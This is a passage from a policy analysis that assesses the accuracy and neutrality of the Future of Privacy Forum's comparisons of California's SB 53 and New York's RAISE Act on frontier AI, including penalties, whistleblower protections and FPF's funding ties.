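Gluck was partly right about "demonstrable evidence". Under the RAISE Act as passed, developers would not have had to report an incident that broke one worker's arm unless it also showed an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires no such evidence when tampering with a model's weights injures someone.

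The amendments removed that test, but Gluck repeated the sentence about it in her January chart, just above her statement that the two laws define a critical safety incident "identically". The definitions are identical, and neither contains the phrase "demonstrable evidence". The closest wording is in the item on deceptive models.

Before the amendments, New York had no 24-hour rule, so California was stricter in emergencies even though its ordinary deadline was longer. FPF's January post suggests that the 24-hour report goes to New York's Department of Financial Services, but under the RAISE Act developers must send it to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident. California's rule is the same, as both charts correctly say.

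FPF also noted that members of the public can report incidents, which might make developers worry about unverified claims. The reports are confidential. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page of California's emergency office, Cal OES, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The office must publish only anonymized, combined information about incidents, in annual reports to the governor and legislature starting in 2027.

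### Federal rules as a substitute

None of FPF's four documents mentions that both states can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of state ones. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, meeting that standard satisfies California's reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. New York copied this provision but also requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

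This omission is significant, especially in the January post, which discusses federal pressure on state laws and the burden of complying with several sets of rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer present the provision as a way to avoid duplicate or conflicting requirements, and note that even nonbinding federal guidance could qualify. But the provision covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports. The two states might also reach different decisions about the same federal rule. A rule with a 15-day deadline could match California's standard but would probably be too lenient for New York's.

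### Penalties

All three texts set maximum penalties and make the amount depend on how serious the violation is.

| | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE as passed | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE as amended | $1 million | $3 million |

FPF reported these figures correctly, except in one line of the appendix to the January chart, which gives New York's maximum for later violations as $2 million. According to the Assembly committee, California's maximum had also been $10 million until legislators reduced it.

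The penalties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers. Alder must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. Gluck's California columns correctly list large frontier developers as the companies the attorney general can sue, but she didn't explain what this means for smaller ones. She is right that smaller firms also have duties under these laws, but those duties are much harder to enforce.

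In January, Gluck also wrote that New York's attorney general could seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The RAISE Act as passed allowed this, but the section she cites from the amended act provides only for civil penalties. The attorney general might still be able to seek an injunction under other New York laws.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

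FPF wrongly wrote in its October post and both charts that SB 53 protects "employees or contractors". Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, as the Assembly committee recorded. An outside safety tester who relied on FPF's description could mistakenly expect protection under SB 53. FPF correctly defines a covered employee a few lines away in the same charts.

Gluck also confused the two classes of developer here. Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but she wrote that every frontier developer must. She placed the burden of proof in retaliation cases on large developers, although it can fall on any frontier developer. The employee must first show that reporting the problem contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate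 reasons.

FPF correctly reported that neither version of the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. As introduced, the bill included a section on employees' rights, according to the New York Legislature's original text, but lawmakers dropped it before passage. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that the final act leaves out such protections because New York's existing law may already provide them. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects workers, including independent contractors, who report violations of law or substantial dangers to public health or safety. A contractor at an AI company may therefore have more protection in New York than under SB 53.

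## Did FPF take a side?

FPF did not endorse or oppose SB 53 or the RAISE Act in its comparisons, and its wording doesn't consistently favor either law. Its choice of topics does favor readers at the companies that have to comply. FPF explains at length what each duty would mean for a developer but says almost nothing about whether either law would make a catastrophe less likely. In 2025 a US senator accused FPF of promoting AI regulation in the states, and several companies that build large AI models have staff on its advisory bodies, but neither fact shows that the comparisons are biased.

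### FPF's policy on bills

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) writes on its US legislation team's web page that it "does not typically support or oppose particular bills", and that the team instead explains the practical and legal implications of proposals. The word "typically" allows for exceptions. The page is undated, but its newest entry concerns comments that FPF filed on 26 October 2026, so the statement may be more recent than the comparisons.

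FPF advises governments on policy. Its October 2026 comments dealt with Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions. In March 2025 it sent the White House comments on the administration's planned AI strategy and applauded the administration for seeking to develop one (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). FPF's *2024 Annual Report* describes it as "a public voice for balanced, technology-optimistic policy" and mentions expert testimony on draft legislation. So FPF has general views on technology policy, though it usually does not tell legislators how to vote.

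### Who took positions on SB 53

The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 ends with a register of more than 50 entries in support and nine in opposition. FPF is not listed on either side.

The supporters include Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. Four other groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The privacy organizations Oakland Privacy and the Public Interest Privacy Center also registered support, so FPF's absence doesn't simply reflect a lack of interest in frontier AI among privacy groups.

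The register is good evidence that FPF had not formally joined either side in California. It doesn't show whether FPF gave legislators private advice, and it doesn't cover letters to New York legislators or to Hochul's staff. None of FPF's four documents mentions a position on the RAISE Act.

### Does the wording favor one law?

FPF's documents are mostly descriptive, but some phrases present a provision as an advantage or a problem. The table sorts the clearest examples by the law they describe.

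| Subject | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "may help ease compliance"; "could enhance transparency"; "definitional adaptability" | "unverified public claims"; "compliance uncertainty"; "faster revision cycles" |
| RAISE as passed | "clear accountability" | "greater uncertainty" |
| RAISE as amended | "clearer expectations" | "ongoing administrative obligation" |
| State laws together | None | "compliance patchwork"; "patchwork of requirements" |

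Both laws receive praise and criticism, often for narrow provisions. Gluck saw "clear accountability" in the original New York bill's requirement that companies put senior staff in charge of compliance. She attributed "greater uncertainty" to the same bill's less detailed list of what a safety protocol had to contain. In January she applied some of the phrases used about California's law to both states' laws, because New York had copied the provisions. She thought New York's list of factors for sharing incident reports between agencies might give developers "clearer expectations", and described the state's ownership filing as an "ongoing administrative obligation".

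Most of these phrases reflect the developer's point of view, since uncertainty, revision cycles and administrative work are problems for a company's legal department. Only "clear accountability" and "could enhance transparency" describe benefits the public might also care about, and Gluck immediately follows the second with a concern developers might have about unverified claims.

People who want a federal law to override state laws often use the word "patchwork", but it isn't a sign of opposition to state regulation. Anthropic complained of a patchwork in its letter supporting SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) ended its October post by noting the potential for a patchwork as more states introduced bills. In January, FPF wrote that differences between the two bills had raised concerns about a patchwork, and that Hochul's amendments had narrowed those differences. That wording favors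 similar laws over different ones. In October, New York could have reduced the patchwork only by moving closer to California or by dropping its bill, but FPF presented alignment as an open question and didn't recommend it.

FPF comes closest to taking a side when it describes SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The October post calls the provisions that SB 53 left out the "most controversial" ones and reports critics' objections to the kill switch, but gives no supporter's reason for wanting it. It also calls SB 1047's reporting deadline "strict" and its penalties "steep". A reader could conclude that legislators had mainly removed bad ideas. The post is more balanced about SB 53 itself, giving one clause to supporters and one to critics.

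Some of the wording is too inconsistent to reveal a preference. In January, FPF's post called New York's penalties "slightly higher" than California's. Gluck's chart called California's "slightly lower" in one line and New York's "significantly higher" a few lines later. All three descriptions refer to the same figures. The word "significantly" was also in the chart from October, when New York's maximum was ten times as high, so she probably kept the sentence and changed the numbers.

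FPF's factual errors lean more clearly in one direction. Most of those about SB 53, such as the claim that it protects contractors, make its duties look broader than they are. It is hard to say which side these errors help, because a broader law looks more burdensome to a company and more protective to a worker. The errors about the RAISE Act as passed went both ways, because the "strict liability" label made the bill look harsher and the misread causation test made it look more lenient.

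Confusion between versions of the bills explains some of these errors better than bias does. The California Assembly's staff made a similar mistake in their own short comparison, crediting the RAISE Act with whistleblower protections that the final bill lacked. Their footnote links to an earlier version of the bill.

### What the comparisons leave out

In the four documents, FPF mentions only once that either law might reduce risk, and it attributes the idea to SB 53's supporters. It doesn't discuss whether publishing a framework changes how a company behaves, whether the laws would cover the most dangerous models, or whether state officials could recognize a bad safety plan.

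People were already debating these questions when FPF wrote. In its letter to the California Assembly, Anthropic argued that companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A law that held every large developer to its commitments would reduce that pressure. Anthropic also said that it and other leading developers already followed many of the practices in SB 53, which suggests that the law would mainly stop companies from abandoning these practices rather than introduce new ones.

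Opponents also made a safety argument against SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that a small developer can build a powerful model. Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The objection has some force, since SB 53 doesn't require a safety framework from developers below its revenue threshold. FPF explained the threshold without mentioning this criticism.

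Public incident reporting is another example. Newsom's experts recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, because together they would give the state more evidence about what goes wrong. FPF didn't mention this reason. It also didn't mention that, according to the Assembly's analysis, California's emergency office must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review one from the public. That discretion makes unverified claims less of a problem.

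FPF also says little about what legislators cut from SB 53. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030. Assembly staff thought this requirement fit the expert group's emphasis on outside evaluation, but legislators removed it shortly before the bill passed. In its October post, FPF says that SB 53 lacks the audits in SB 1047 but doesn't mention that SB 53 once included audits too.

However, the selection doesn't amount to a case for industry, because FPF also left out several of the business groups' complaints. The groups said that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, that 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could punish them. FPF didn't estimate how much money or staff time a company would need to comply with either law, so readers can't tell from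 the comparisons whether the laws are worth the expense.

A legal comparison doesn't have to answer such questions, and SB 53 was days old when FPF published its first one, so nobody had evidence of the law's effects. But the omission limits what readers can conclude. For example, when FPF wrote that the New York bill was stricter in enforcement, it was comparing maximum penalties and legal standards, not how likely either state was to catch a violation.

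### How Carnegie used the same facts

Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in February 2026, drew a political conclusion from much the same comparison. They argued that the laws' "overwhelming convergence matters" because it weakens the case for federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. Supporters of preemption had predicted that states would impose many conflicting rules on AI developers. Phillips-Robins and Singer replied that, on frontier AI, New York had copied much of California's law, so developers did not yet face a substantial additional burden.

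FPF gave more attention to the laws' remaining differences than to their similarities, which suits its readers. A company that already complies with SB 53 needs to know about New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership filing more than it needs to know that everything else matches. The similarities matter more to someone deciding whether Congress should intervene.

Carnegie's article also covers politics and enforcement, which FPF mostly avoids. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that Hochul gave no public explanation for moving the bill toward California's model. They suggest that this model seemed less likely to provoke the industry, and report that many people saw the change as a concession to technology companies. They also ask whether either state has the expertise to enforce its law, and warn that the laws could be "merely symbolic". FPF described what Hochul's amendments removed but not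 why she wanted them, and its discussion of enforcement was about who can sue and for how much.

Later events partly supported both emphases. In June 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a draft federal bill with the state laws, including the Illinois bill then awaiting signature. The Illinois bill kept the common core, as Carnegie would have hoped, but it also added audits and adopted New York's reporting deadline, maximum penalty for repeat violations and ownership filing. Companies therefore face a growing set of duties built on the same definitions, which is more work than Carnegie anticipated but less confusing than a true patchwork.

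FPF's June article is a useful test of its neutrality because the federal draft directly threatened the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed barring states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. FPF said the clause would probably affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill most. It called the clause much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, and warned that the line between developing and deploying a model would be hard to draw. It did not say whether Congress should adopt the clause.

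### The 2025 dispute over FPF's neutrality

FPF had to defend its neutrality on state AI laws before it published the comparisons. It had organized the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, in which more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states discussed AI legislation, and described its own role as that of a "neutral convenor" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). A bipartisan steering committee of lawmakers and officials, chaired by Connecticut Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, set the agenda. Some meetings included outside experts, and others were open only to lawmakers and their staff.

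Critics of state AI laws accused FPF of using the group to spread regulation. FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied on 25 February 2025 that FPF was non-partisan and got more than 90 percent of its funding from the private sector. He said that FPF did not work to bring European-style regulation to the states, and had neither helped with a contested Texas AI bill nor taken a position on it. He also announced that FPF would leave the group so that misperceptions about the group would not damage FPF's wider work.

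Polonetsky's statement is non-partisan, but it does express policy views. He agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States, and wrote that US companies needed to succeed against China. He also defended the working group as a way to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws. FPF's concern about patchworks predates its comparison of the two frontier laws. Tatiana Rice had made the same point to Fox News in October 2024, describing the worries of companies that FPF works with.

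Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Polonetsky dated 7 April 2025 that FPF's role as a mediator "doesn't mean it lacks a point of view" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He questioned whether federal grants had influenced its "state advocacy efforts" and demanded records of its lobbyists, its AI meetings and its work with the state lawmakers. It is unclear whether FPF replied.

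Cruz's evidence was stronger on some points than on others. He listed comments FPF had sent to federal agencies and a 2024 letter to Connecticut legislators about a single AI bill. These show that FPF takes part in policymaking, which it doesn't deny. He also showed that FPF had retitled a 2024 press release about its federal grants. The original title said the grants would advance President Biden's executive order on AI, and the new one mentioned only privacy technology and AI. FPF made this change after President Trump revoked the order, according to Cruz, so it may have been adjusting its public image to suit the new administration.

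The claim about Texas is weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, a press release about the letter, called FPF a "key player" in creating the Texas bill. Polonetsky had denied this six weeks earlier, saying that the bill's sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, had worked with a conservative Texas think tank. Capriglione sat on the working group's steering committee, but that doesn't show FPF helped write his bill. A footnote in Cruz's letter lists the Texas bill among those "developed with FPF's assistance" without citing evidence.

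The letter mentions neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act, and Cruz sent it six months before the first comparison. The steering committee included a New York senator, Kristen Gonzalez, and an official from California's privacy agency, but none of the two laws' main sponsors. Cruz complained that FPF refused to name the group's other members, so the sponsors could have attended without appearing on the public list. But nothing in this dispute suggests that FPF helped draft either law.

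### FPF's funders and advisers

Cruz suspected FPF of wanting too much regulation. Because FPF relies on private money, others might suspect the opposite, that it is too close to the companies legislators want to regulate. FPF's published lists show ties to several AI developers, but not how much each company pays.

In August 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Advisory Board* page listed employees of OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Canadian developer Cohere, but nobody from Google, Anthropic or xAI. When FPF's Center for AI started in 2024, its leadership council had members from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Both bodies include academics, and the advisory board has people from consumer groups such as the National Consumers League. FPF says that advisory board members serve in a personal capacity and don't necessarily endorse its positions.

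A seat on the advisory board suggests that a company pays FPF, but doesn't prove it. In February 2026, FPF offered companies a $25,000 membership that included a seat. Members paying $100,000 or more also received strategic guidance on public policy from FPF's leaders. FPF later changed at least one price on its membership page, but still invited companies to join. In its annual report for 2024, FPF thanks its corporate members without naming them as funders, but names some foundations and federal agencies that supported particular projects.

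The comparisons don't consistently make the laws look worse or repeat the arguments of companies that opposed them, so these ties matter less than they otherwise would. The companies also disagreed with one another. Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups fought it. The influence of FPF's members is easier to see in its choice of subject. In its annual report, FPF promises its more than 220 member organizations "compliance-focused legislative tracking and analysis", and the comparisons of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit that description.
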